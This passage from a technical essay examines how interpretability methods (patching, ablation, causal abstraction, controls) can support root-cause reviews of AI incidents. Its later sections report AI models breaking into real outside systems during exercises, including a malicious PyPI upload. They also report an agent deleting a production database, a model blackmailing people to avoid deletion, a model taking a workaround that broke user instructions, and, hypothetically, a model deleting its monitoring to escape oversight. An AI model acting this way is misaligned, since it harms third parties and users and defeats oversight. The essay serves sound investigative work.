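| None | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | harmful |
| Patch either component | −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 | safe |
| Ablate either component | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | harmful |

Patching overstates each component's role because it removes 0.5 points of support for the harmful answer and also adds a full point of opposition that was absent from the incident. Ablation understates each component's role because the other component is enough to keep the answer harmful. A reviewer who saw only the ablation results might attribute them to self-repair, although none occurs in this example. Patching does not always have the larger effect; in the earlier dose example, zero ablation did.

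Khemais ablates a component by editing its weights, removing a few directions from the matrix through which it writes to the residual stream. The edit affects every prompt, whereas patching affects a single run. On any one prompt, however, editing one component's weights gives the same result as removing those directions from its activation. In the tests, the results of the two methods differed by less than 0.00001 logits.

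Patching and ablation also disagreed in a small transformer that Khemais trained to look up values in a short list. Patching one MLP layer moved the score by slightly more than the full difference between the two prompts' scores and changed 85% of the answers. Ablating the same layer's weights left 57% of the answers correct. In another network, ablating one head made the model apply a conversion rule on 93% of the prompts that didn't call for it. Ablating that head together with the MLP in the same layer made the model fail to apply the rule on 98% of the prompts that did call for it. A larger ablation can therefore reverse an error instead of making it worse. These networks had only three or four layers, so the results show that such disagreements can occur in trained networks but don't establish how often they occur in a chatbot.

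### Four ways an explanation can fail

A well-behaved intervention can still support a wrong explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) sorts the failures into four types, which would look like this in the medicines case:

| Failure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result varies with the sample or settings, or nobody corrected for the number of tests | A head looks important on 20 prompts but not on the next 20 |
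| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | The reviewer considers only single heads, but 50 components contributed a little each |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | "Head A did it" and "head B did it" both predict every answer |
| Mismatch between quantity and claim | The measured quantity isn't what the claim is about | A layer's activations reveal the doctor's approval, and the report concludes that the network used them |

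The paper treats non-identifiability as the most fundamental problem because better statistics can't fix it. In its example, two components copy an input X (A = X and B = X), and an output Y is 1 if either component is on. Researchers often test a proposed explanation by ablating everything outside it and checking that the output survives. "A alone" passes this test perfectly because Y still equals X when B is off. "B alone" and "A and B together" pass equally well. Testing more prompts would not distinguish the three explanations, and choosing the smallest would still not decide between A and B.

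Turning on one component at a time while X is 0 does separate the explanations. When A is turned on, the real network outputs 1, but "B alone" predicts 0. Turning on B rules out "A alone" in the same way, which leaves "A and B together". A reviewer who has only the incident's prompt, where X is 1, can get the same result by ablating each component in turn. For example, "A alone" predicts that the output will vanish when A is ablated, but the output remains.

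Adding interventions can only reduce the number of explanations that fit exactly. But in a large network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish between them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends reporting all the remaining explanations instead of picking one.

### What a random network rules out

The paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had deliberately run many tests without correcting for how many they ran. The equivalent for a neural network is to analyse one with random weights, which has learned nothing.

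In the paper, a randomly initialised BERT, an early Google language model, processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Several patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from activations, also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

Correcting for multiple tests would remove the correlations, but it wouldn't solve a problem found in a larger experiment. The researchers trained probes on 1,000 sentences, using the real BERT and 100 randomly initialised copies. Probes on every layer of the real BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. In a similar test on parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. The sentiment probes probably worked on the random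 copies because words such as "dreadful" already indicate the sentiment, and enough of this information survives random layers for a probe to find it.

The p-value in this test is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

so 20 random networks are enough to reach 0.048. A low value rules out the possibility that the architecture and the input words would have produced the result without any training. It doesn't show that the network uses the information or that no other explanation fits. A high value doesn't show that a layer lacks the information either, only that the trained layer shows no clear gain over a random one.

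A reviewer can't reproduce the incident in a network with random weights, because its outputs about medicines are meaningless, but can still run the whole search for important components on it and record the largest effect found. If the search regularly finds one head that accounts for half of a meaningless margin, finding such a head in the real network is weak evidence. The paper also suggests controls that change less, such as randomising one block of layers, and notes that each control tests something different.

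### Checks a reviewer can ask for

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes evidence as strong when patching a component restores the behaviour, ablating it destroys the behaviour, both effects carry over to new examples, and patching unrelated parts of the network serves as a control.

The control components should resemble the component under review. Suppose that ablating a head lowers the harm margin by 1.4. The reviewer could ablate 100 other components, choosing replacement values that change the residual stream by the same amount at the same layer. If three of them lower the margin by at least 1.4, the formula above gives p = 4/101, or about 0.04. The changes should match in size because almost any real component would look important compared with a control that barely disturbs the network. For example, removing a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically removes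 only about 1/64 of an activation's length.

A scan of many components needs a stricter standard because some will pass by chance. At a threshold of 0.05, about seven of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would do so. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.00035, which would require nearly 2,900 controls for each head. Another method takes less compute. It repeats the whole scan under control conditions and compares the best real head with the best head from each control scan.

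Testing an explanation on held-out prompts, which played no part in forming it, helps show whether it fits only the examples that suggested it. For example, in Khemais's first 14 ablations, a single measurement separated the cases where the theory predicted the network's answers well from those where it predicted them badly, with a clear gap between the two groups. When Khemais fixed that rule and applied it to all 39 possible ablations, it failed in nine, and seven fell inside the gap. The general trend still held, so Khemais withdrew the threshold and kept the weaker claim. In the medicines case, held-out prompts could use other drug pairs and other ways of mentioning a doctor. If the effect vanishes on them, the finding may still be true of the incident, but it is a poor guide to a repair.

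The reviewer should also repeat the ablation with several replacement values, since a result that appears only with zero may be an artifact of that value. The report should give a confidence interval for any average over prompts, treating variants of the same prompt as a group because they aren't independent evidence.

### A negative control for giving in to users

A negative control is an intervention that should have no effect if the explanation is right. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) used one to study why models abandon correct answers when a user objects. They asked eight models up to 568 factual questions each and then challenged the answers, for example by expressing doubt or citing an expert.

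For each model, the researchers computed a direction by taking the average difference in activations between conversations where the model gave in and those where it held firm on the same question. They tested how well the direction distinguished the two outcomes on questions left out of the calculation, using a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Before collecting data, they had decided that a usable direction must score at least 0.70 and beat directions computed from shuffled labels. They then removed the direction at every layer and, on questions they had set aside, counted how often the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

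| Model | Direction's score | Change in switches to a wrong answer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 (failed) | −2.1 points | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 (passed) | −4.8 points | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 (passed) | +1.4 points | −2.0 to +4.8 |

Aamir and Bin Adil used the direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had failed the test, as the negative control. They argue that if removing any direction disturbed a model enough to change its behaviour, removing this one should have done so too. Removing it had no detectable effect, so they conclude that the change in Qwen2.5-7B came from removing a specific mechanism.

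The control's interval includes a fall of 4.8 points, so it can't rule out an effect as large as the one in the bigger model. The two changes differ by 2.7 points, roughly one standard error of that difference. The control also comes from a different network. Showing that the effect in Qwen2.5-7B was specific would require removing other directions of matched size from that same model. The interval for Qwen2.5-7B still excludes zero, which is reasonable evidence that removing the direction made the model switch less often. Even so, about three quarters of the switches remained, and Aamir and Bin Adil say they have not located the mechanism of this behaviour.

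In the same study, the failed direction had clearly outperformed a shuffled-label control, so a statistically significant pattern in the activations need not have a detectable effect on behaviour. Running the same model at lower numerical precision also changed about one in ten of the labels given to its conversations, which is more than enough to hide a five-point difference or create a false one.

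### Confidence intervals that allow for checking as you go

Reviewers rarely fix the number of tests in advance. They might look at the results after 100 runs, decide whether to continue, and stop when the evidence looks good. An ordinary 95% confidence interval doesn't allow for this, because each extra look adds another chance that the interval misses the true average. Asiaee offers a sequence of intervals that all contain the true average with a probability of at least 95%, so reviewers can check the results as often as they like and stop at any time.

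Each test must produce a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of the normal behaviour that a patch restores. If an evaluator fixes the number of tests, n, in advance, a standard formula gives a margin of error of √(ln(2/0.05)/(2n)), which is 0.030 for 2,000 tests. The margin rises to 0.070 in a simple version that lets the evaluator check the results throughout. A more efficient version works like a gambler betting against a proposed average score, say 0.90. If 0.90 is right, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever grows twentyfold is at most one in 20. If the money does grow that much, the evaluator can reject 0.90. In Asiaee's tests on GPT-2 small, this version had a margin of only about 0.005 after 2,000 runs.

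The guarantee holds only if the evaluator states which population of prompts and which interventions the claim covers, and draws the prompts independently from that population. An evaluator who samples likely failures more heavily has to reweight the results, and one who scans many components has to correct for multiple comparisons. The evaluator also has to clip scores to the range from 0 to 1, which would hide a patch that restores more than 100% of the behaviour or makes it worse.

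The choice of interventions can change the conclusion. Asiaee took a network that recognises handwritten digits and tested a simplified version of it by swapping some internal values for those from another image. The simplified and full networks agreed 99% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

Asiaee says that the method solves estimation, not identification. For example, he tested five groups of between 3 and 13 heads as explanations of how GPT-2 small completes sentences with the right name. Within 120 tests, the method certified that all five restored at least 90% of the behaviour, so we can't tell from the certificates alone which group is the right explanation.

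The guarantee adds little for a single incident. On a fixed prompt, the network gives the same harm margin every time, apart from rounding, so there is no average to estimate. The guarantee is useful when a reviewer claims that an ablation works on a whole class of prompts. But it covers only the prompts in the declared population, and variations a reviewer makes up may differ from what users later type.

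### Is a useful explanation enough?

One could argue that an explanation is good enough for a review if it helps a developer predict when the harm will recur and prevent it, even if it isn't the one true explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is largely consistent with this view, since it treats explanations as models built for a purpose. Grant and colleagues also think that many practical projects can manage with a large enough set of test interventions.

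Much of this is right when ablation is used as a remedy. If the developer deploys the ablated network, its unusual activations become the system's normal ones, and the important question is how that system behaves. The developer can test this on many prompts without determining which head caused the original answer. If the repaired network gives good answers through a hidden pathway, and keeps doing so in other contexts, the pathway matters less to the developer than to an investigator.

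But an explanation can predict an output without showing how to prevent it. In the example with two copies of X, the explanation "A alone" predicts the output on every ordinary prompt, yet removing A would prevent nothing. An explanation meant to guide a repair therefore has to pass tests of that repair, and those tests also need controls and confidence intervals. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same point about benchmarks of usefulness, which can also produce false discoveries. If a repaired chatbot gives no harmful answer in 300 independent test conversations, for example, its true rate of harmful answers could still be about 1%. If the original rate was also 1%, the test gives very little evidence that the repair worked.

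The pragmatic reply also does not answer the question if the review has to explain what happened. A filter that blocks all questions about drug interactions would prevent the harm, but it would not show why the network answered "Yes". Developers who signed the EU's code of practice have to provide a root cause analysis as well as a remedy, so showing that the harm has stopped is not enough. If they name a component as the cause, they need evidence about the original run.

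## Say what the components represent

Suppose a reviewer of the Replit deletion finds that ablating neuron 11,065 makes the agent skip the tests that wipe the database, and that the result holds with matched controls and on held-out prompts. This finding still doesn't explain what went wrong. The network may have classified the production database as disposable, or it may have classified it correctly but given the task more weight. Ablating the neuron could stop the tests in either case.

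To choose between these accounts, the reviewer has to say what the neuron's activation stood for. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. For the judgement that a database is disposable, they would be:

- **Information.** The activation differs between prompts with disposable databases and prompts with production ones.
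- **Use.** The network relies on this difference when it decides whether to run the tests.
- **Misrepresentation.** The activation can be wrong, taking its "disposable" value when the database is a production one.

Ablation is evidence that the network used a component, but it doesn't show what information the network was using. Misrepresentation matters most for the review, because saying "the network misjudged the database" means claiming that the network misrepresented it.

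### Matching a small model to the network

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple SCM correctly describes a complicated one. The reviewer proposes a high-level model with a few meaningful variables and aligns each variable with a part of the network. The high-level model is an abstraction of the network if matching interventions on the two always have matching results. If i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) the matching intervention on the high-level model, and τ a translation from activations to high-level values, then

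τ(network after i) = high-level model after ω(i)

Researchers test claims about what components represent with interchange interventions, also called activation patching. They make matching swaps in the network and the high-level model and compare the outputs.

For example, let x₁ be 1 if the prompt describes a disposable database and x₂ be 1 if the task calls for running the tests. The high-level model has one intermediate variable, the judgement J, and an output R, which is 1 if the agent runs the tests:

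J = x₁

R = J × x₂

The network has two neurons and a margin m, the logit for running the tests minus the logit for not running them:

n₁ = x₁ + x₂

n₂ = x₁ − x₂

m = 3n₁ + n₂ − 5

Prompt 1 has a disposable database and a task that calls for the tests, while Prompt 2 has neither. The reviewer could align J with neuron 1 or with the direction (n₁ + n₂)/2, which always equals x₁. Swapping the value along that direction leaves (n₁ − n₂)/2 unchanged.

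| Run | n₁ | n₂ | m | Network | High-level model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | runs tests | runs tests |
| Prompt 2 | 0 | 0 | −5 | doesn't | doesn't |
| Prompt 1 with neuron 1 from prompt 2 | 0 | 0 | −5 | doesn't | doesn't |
| Prompt 2 with neuron 1 from prompt 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | runs tests | doesn't |
| Prompt 1 with the direction from prompt 2 | 1 | −1 | −3 | doesn't | doesn't |
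| Prompt 2 with the direction from prompt 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | doesn't | doesn't |

Changing neuron 1 in prompt 1 stops the tests, so the neuron affects whether they run. But it also carries information about the task, so moving its value into prompt 2 starts tests that the task doesn't call for. The direction gives the correct result in both cases. DAS learns such directions by rotating the axes of activation space.

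Once the reviewer has used other prompts to find the direction for J, they can measure J in the incident. If J is near 1 although the prompt described a production database, the network misjudged the database. The reviewer can then set J to 0 and see whether the agent still runs the tests. If J was near 0 in the incident, something else explains why the agent ran the tests.

Calling this a misjudgement raises a difficulty. A high-level model with the rule "J = x₁, except on this prompt" would fit the network better, and J would then be correct by definition. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the simpler model may still explain more, for instance because simple algorithms tend to predict better or because the wider system treats the odd output as an error. The second reason is easy to defend in a review, because the user lost a database.

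### What an accuracy score leaves open

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions in which the network and the high-level model give the same output. In the example, the direction scores 100% and neuron 1 scores 50%.

Intermediate scores are hard to interpret. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether a score of 70% means that the analysis mostly succeeded or that the high-level model is completely misleading. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) give an example of the second case in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They trained GPT-2 small to evaluate statements of the form "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃" and found a place in the network that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 78%. It actually held only o₃, which matches the final answer whenever "o₁ and o₂" is false,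 as it was for three quarters of the inputs.

Low scores are also ambiguous. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* used a version of DAS to look for the carried digit in four-digit addition problems. Swapping the subspace that DAS found produced the predicted answer in only 1.6% of held-out cases for one version of the model and 12.5% for another. The network may not store the carry as a separate variable at that point, or the search may have failed to find it.

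### Unrestricted alignments fit almost anything

A rotation is only one way to translate activations into high-level values. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the translation can be any invertible function, however complicated, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
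- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Thinking of the translation as a lookup table makes the result less surprising. Each prompt produces its own pattern of activations, so the table can assign a value of J to every prompt, even if the network never computes anything like J. After a swap, the table can supply activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting.

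The theorem proves only that such a translation exists, so they also tried to learn some. In one task, a small network had to classify two pairs of items as alike if the items matched in both pairs or differed in both. With linear translations, the IIA of the natural algorithm fell sharply in the third layer. With a flexible nonlinear translation, it was almost perfect in every layer, which removed the apparent evidence about where the network stored each variable. Even in networks with random weights, the most complex translation reached an IIA of more than 80%.

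The result was stronger with Pythia language models on the indirect-object task, where the high-level variable recorded the order in which the two names appeared. Only the two larger of the four models learned the task, but the nonlinear translation matched the algorithm to all four, and the match was perfect before any training. An untrained network doesn't satisfy the theorem's last assumption and has no algorithm for the task, so the translation must have supplied the algorithm.

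The IIA was low when the test sentences used names that were absent from the training sentences. It also stayed near 50% with every translation for one of the algorithms for comparing pairs. The researchers attribute this second result to a translation network that was too small.

### What justifies a restriction

The theorem doesn't apply to simple translations, such as linear ones, so one response is to allow only those. But it isn't obvious why a network would store its variables in a form that simple translations can recover. Sutter and colleagues describe a dilemma between a linear search, which may miss variables the network uses, and an unrestricted search, which finds variables it doesn't use.

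Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that, without a restriction, a network implements almost every algorithm. They keep this unrestricted version as a minimal notion of implementation because an experimenter can learn how to control the network from even a contrived translation. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what happens on new inputs. If a child can judge whether two faces are the same or different, the same ability should work for two arrows. A lookup table built from faces would fail because it has no entry for arrows. Likewise, if J really stands for "disposable", it should take the right values for a staging server or an old backup that wasn't used to find it.

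On this view, linearity is a working assumption, reasonable if it leads to good predictions. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that later parts of a system can easily read information stored along a direction, and they cite work in which linearly located variables helped predict how models would handle altered tasks. In 2025 they knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks do. In the Pythia experiments, linear translations became accurate at roughly the same pace as the largest model learned the task, whereas the most complex translation was nearly perfect throughout. Sutter and colleagues think this intuitively favours linearity but say they can't justify the intuition formally. The linear IIA sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, so even a linear translation may partly learn the task itself.

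Geiger, Harding and Icard also say that if we wanted to explain only one precisely specified behaviour of one system at one time, we could hardly ask for more than the unrestricted notion provides. But the unrestricted notion is no use in a review of a single incident, even though that may look like such a case, because it would support "the network misjudged the database" and "the network put the task first" equally well. The reviewer needs new prompts to decide between them, even if the finding concerns only one prompt.

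### Linear alignments can mislead too

Allowing only linear translations doesn't fully solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" from the number of the subject. The researchers imagine adding a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Suppose the value along the model's number direction is −1 for a singular subject, and any positive value produces "are". A linear translation can link gender to number, so that replacing the gender of "man" with that of "woman" also adds 4 to the value along the number direction. The swap then changes the verb to "are", as if the model used gender to choose it.

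A parasite feature is a variable that combines a direction that separates the prompts with an unrelated direction that controls the output. An invertible linear translation can provably always create one if both directions exist and the groups of prompts are far enough apart compared with the spread within each group. Under stricter conditions, a pure rotation can do it too. In Pythia-1B, a trained translation made the verb appear to depend on gender.

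A more worrying case involved a variable that researchers had seriously proposed. It would be natural for Llama-3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, to represent whether to carry a one. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but when Sutter, Yao and colleagues added a small linear step that acted on just two dimensions, swaps in one late layer changed the tens digit as predicted. Yet removing both dimensions left accuracy at 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random pairs. This is strong evidence, though not proof, that the network hardly needed the two dimensions for addition. The researchers acknowledge that self-repair could hide some of the damage, and accuracy was slightly lower than after removing most random pairs.

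The same could happen with J. A transformer very likely has one direction that separates production databases from test ones, because the words in the prompt differ, and another that makes running the tests more likely. A linear search could combine the two directions even if the first played no part in the decision. Checks for unnatural activations might not detect this, because the swap can produce activations that are common on other prompts.

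One test is to remove J's direction and see whether the agent stops treating the two kinds of database differently. The other is to move unaltered prompts to many points in the plane the search found, and map which output the network gives at each. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found that for a genuine feature, such as the subject's number, unaltered prompts already lay in the region that produced their own output. For the parasites, the direction that separated the prompts was at right angles to the one that changed the output.

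### Different explanations for different prompts

A network may also handle different prompts in different ways, so that no single high-level model fits them all. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers between 1 and 10. Early layers kept the numbers separate, and by layer 11 only the total remained. In the layers between, high-level models such as "add the first two, then the third" fitted only some swaps.

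Their solution is a combined model, which assigns each input to one of several high-level models. Inputs that none of them fits go to a trivial model that specifies no intermediate steps. The strength of the explanation is the share of inputs assigned to a non-trivial model. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives an IIA of 100% but explains nothing, so reviewers have to weigh accuracy against strength.

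In a second task, the network evaluated 64 logical expressions. When the researchers required an IIA of 100%, no single model covered more than half of the inputs, while two combinations covered 75% and 88%. However, the researchers sorted the inputs by the results of the swaps, which partly explains the high accuracy within each group. Li and colleagues address this by training a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. In one test, they gave a Gemma model ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then asked who had filled the cup. The hypothesis that the model finds the answer by the statement's position worked for the first three statements and the last, but not for the six in between. A classifier that used features from inside the network picked out inputs on which the hypothesis had an IIA of 98%.

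This matters for a review because the prompt behind an incident is often unusual. Suppose a high-level model fits every swap among 950 of 1,000 prompts but no swap involving the other 50. Its overall IIA is about 90%, but if the incident's prompt is one of the 50, the high-level model explains nothing about the incident. The reviewer should therefore pair the incident's prompt with many others, swap J in both directions and report the accuracy of those swaps separately.

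Li and colleagues first discard every input that the network gets wrong, so that they don't confuse a bad explanation with a bad answer. This usual procedure would exclude the incident, so a reviewer has to put it back in. The reviewer can't take the incident's value of J from the text of the prompt, because that would assume that the network read the text correctly. The reviewer can test the hypothesis that J was wrongly 1 by copying J from the incident into a session where the task called for the tests but the agent rightly left a production database alone. If the hypothesis is right, the agent should then run the tests.

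### Are there parts that can change independently?

Interventions in an SCM require parts that can change one at a time. Attention heads and neurons can, but it is less clear that a trained network has a judgement about the database that can change while its other judgements stay the same.

The mathematics of causal abstraction doesn't establish what the components represent. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that any invertible translation yields interventions that are formally modular, meaning that each translated variable can be changed without changing the others. Since this includes contrived translations, such modularity is no evidence that the network's own computation has separate parts. Geiger and colleagues also note that abstraction can create cycles, so a high-level model may have them even if the network doesn't. This can happen if one variable stands for a judgement both before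 and after the plan it affects.

The experimental evidence is mixed. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for double dissociations, in which removing one part harms only the first of two abilities and removing another part harms only the second. In a recurrent network trained on several simple tasks, the score for separating two unrelated tasks was 0 when they removed groups of neurons, 0.37 for rotated directions and 0.47 for general linear directions. Two abilities can therefore be separable even when they share all their neurons. In language models, they found directions for grammar and for meaning, but they tested these by retrieving similar sentences, not by ablation. This shows that the two kinds of information are separable, but not that the network uses them separately.

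*From Isolation to Entanglement* reports that steering one sparse autoencoder feature usually affected many unrelated concepts, although some concepts had a feature that changed little else. The correlations between features and concepts did not predict these side effects. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* examines which changes of representation preserve a given abstraction, but it assumes that the blocks are already separate.

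Some properties may be too closely connected to separate. Li and colleagues examined an attempt to isolate a city's language from its country, continent and time zone in Llama-3.1-8B. The method was designed to separate such attributes, but its IIA on held-out cases was only 14.3%. It worked well for swaps within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones, but failed for most swaps between languages.

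"Disposable" could be similar, because a network that classes a database as disposable may also class it as small, recently created and outside the code freeze. The reviewer can test this by swapping J and then asking the model whether a freeze is in force and what the database contains. If those answers change too, do(J = 0) is not one definite intervention, and the reviewer should list every judgement that changed with J in the finding.

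## Compare component tests with other evidence and choose a remedy

A reviewer of the Replit deletion can test some explanations without examining the network's internals. Adding "this database is in production" to the prompt and rerunning the agent shows whether stating that fact would have changed its choice. Finding and checking an activation direction for "disposable" takes far more work. Component tests are worth that work only if they provide evidence that the transcript and prompt edits don't.

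### Four break-ins by Claude models

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during security exercises. In each exercise, a model had to find a secret on a fictional company's machine. The model was told there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security vendor's database.

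The company said in July that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now says it should not have based such strong claims about the models' beliefs on their own statements. For the new assessment, investigators read the models' written reasoning, asked them further questions, read their activations and resampled edited transcripts. They examined three of the incidents in depth.

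When questioned, Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence it had explained away. Investigators showed separate copies of the model each tool output on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. In the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated the evidence as real for only three actions, about 1% of the total. Part of this gap arises because the copies were asked whether the outputs were real, while the original reasoning didn't address this for 27% of actions. For the other 72%, it described the outputs as part of a simulation. The answers also depended on how the question was worded. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, but in 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read.

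Resampling gave the best evidence about causes because it was the only one of the four methods that changed a suspected cause and measured what the model then did.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the target is real | The model said the target might be real in 88% of runs instead of 11%, but still acted outside the exercise in about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host is on the public internet | No run continued with the original upload, though 22% looked for a simulated way to do it |
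| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company has existed for years | Actions against the target went from 69% to 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner on the target's system forbidding access | Actions against the target fell to 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | No further actions against the target |

The two models therefore needed different information. Opus 4.7 had already written that its target was a real company, so more proof of that changed nothing, but it stopped when someone told it that it had no permission. A third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, had stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name. This was partly luck, because it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the runs resampled from that point.

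These reruns are limited because they began partway through an attack, so the model may have been continuing what it had already done, and because another model simulated the later tool outputs. Anthropic places more trust in the written reasoning and the answers to questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. But for claims about causes, the reruns seem to deserve more weight, especially when a small edit makes a large difference.

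The activations provided less evidence. One tool, the natural language autoencoder, turns an activation into a paragraph of text. In 44 of 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, this text indicated that the environment was real. A second tool measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Words such as "perhaps" scored highly at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. Anthropic regards these results as inconclusive on their own, partly because the autoencoder can produce false statements.

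The assessment reports no ablation, patching or steering, so its activation readings can't show whether a representation of the environment as real affected the upload. Suppose investigators found a direction for "this is real" and raised it to the level it reaches after the explicit line about the public internet. If the upload then stopped, that would suggest the signal was too weak during the incident. If the upload continued, the line probably worked in some other way, perhaps because the model treated it as an instruction. Prompt edits alone cannot easily separate these explanations.

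### Do activation readings improve on the transcript?

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) measured how much such readings add. Their system, CHIVE, samples 30 responses to each prompt and flags unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt in each and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, a Gemma model made a coding error because a function's parameters had misleading names. If that explanation is right, renaming the parameters should prevent the error, which CHIVE can test.

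The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript, a behaviour and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some conditions it could also make five calls to a tool that reads the target model's activations. They tried a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder and an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations. None of the tools improved on Opus 4.8's predictions from the transcript alone. The result was the same for two target models and three families of predictor, and attempts to make better use of the tools did not change it.

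The outputs usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, which the transcript already showed, but almost never stated that one caused the other. In the Gemma case, a reading helped the predictor identify the parameter names as the cause, but other readings missed the relevant fact or were misleading.

This is good evidence against inferring causes from activation readings, but not against ablation, because the tools couldn't change anything. *Would This Change Your Answer?* also defines an explanation as a claim about behaviour, not about internal computation, so a tool could describe the computation correctly and still be no help on this test. Most of the behaviours were simple, and the researchers think something like concealment might be easier to find in activations. They advise treating causal claims from these tools as suggestive until someone has changed the prompt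 or the activations. A component test should face the same comparison. Before running an ablation, a reviewer can write down what the transcript and the prompt edits already predict, to make clear afterwards what the ablation added.

### Mistake or misalignment

Prompt edits show what would have changed an action, but reviewers often also want to know whether the model knew the action was wrong. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls this kind of investigation model forensics. It defines a harmful action as misalignment if the system knowingly violated the user's intent, and as a mistake if it caused harm without realising it.

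The remedy depends on why the model acted as it did. Suppose a model deletes code that monitors its actions. If it was confused and trying to make the program faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands for approval should be enough. If it was trying to escape oversight, it may find a way around the filter, and the developer needs stronger and more expensive measures.

The post lists ten cases of worrying behaviour that turned out to have more innocent explanations. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it. Removing an instruction to consider what the situation meant for its goals reduced the blackmail rate from 86% to 18%. This makes it less likely that a general drive for self-preservation was the main cause, though it doesn't explain the remaining 18%.

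In the post's own case study, a user asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to add an automatic check for type errors (values of the wrong kind) to a software library and then commit a small file (record it in the project's history). The library already contained many type errors, so the new check blocked the commit. The model could either fix them all or use a workaround that broke the user's instructions. It used the workaround in 13% of runs. The model often wrote in its reasoning that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

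The researchers made three tests:

- They reduced the number of errors. If the model was avoiding work, workarounds should become rarer, and they did.
- They asked the model what someone in this position should do. If it had mistakenly thought the errors should stay, it should sometimes have said so, but it never did.
- They let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. If it was hiding the workaround, it should have chosen a narrow review more often after cheating, but it did not.

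They concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence of misalignment. They also warned that they could be wrong, because the model may have recognised the test, misunderstood the choice or been unwilling to cover up its work for some other reason.

The third test checks for concealment, which the definition doesn't require. A model can knowingly break an instruction without hiding it, so the absence of concealment is weak evidence that the model didn't know. Anthropic found no concealment in its four incidents and still judged the behaviour misaligned.

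Recklessness is hard to classify as either misalignment or a mistake. When investigators questioned Opus 4.7 at points during its attack, it said in 75% of answers that it had permission. When they then asked who had given permission, it always conceded that nobody had. It may not have realised that it was breaking the rules, but it had hardly considered whether it was. Anthropic counts this as misalignment, while the forensic definition might make it a mistake. A finding that uses either word should therefore include the definition.

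A component test could help in the Kimi case. A reviewer could use other tasks to find a direction that separates forbidden shortcuts from permitted ones, then measure its value at the moment of the workaround. A "permitted" value would suggest a mistake and a "forbidden" value would suggest misalignment, provided that changing the value also changes the model's choice. The reviewer would still face all the difficulties of establishing what a direction represents.

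### Causes in the training data

So far the weights have been constants. To ask why the network had a harmful component in the first place, the reviewer has to make them endogenous:

W = T(D, s)

Y = f(W, x, u)

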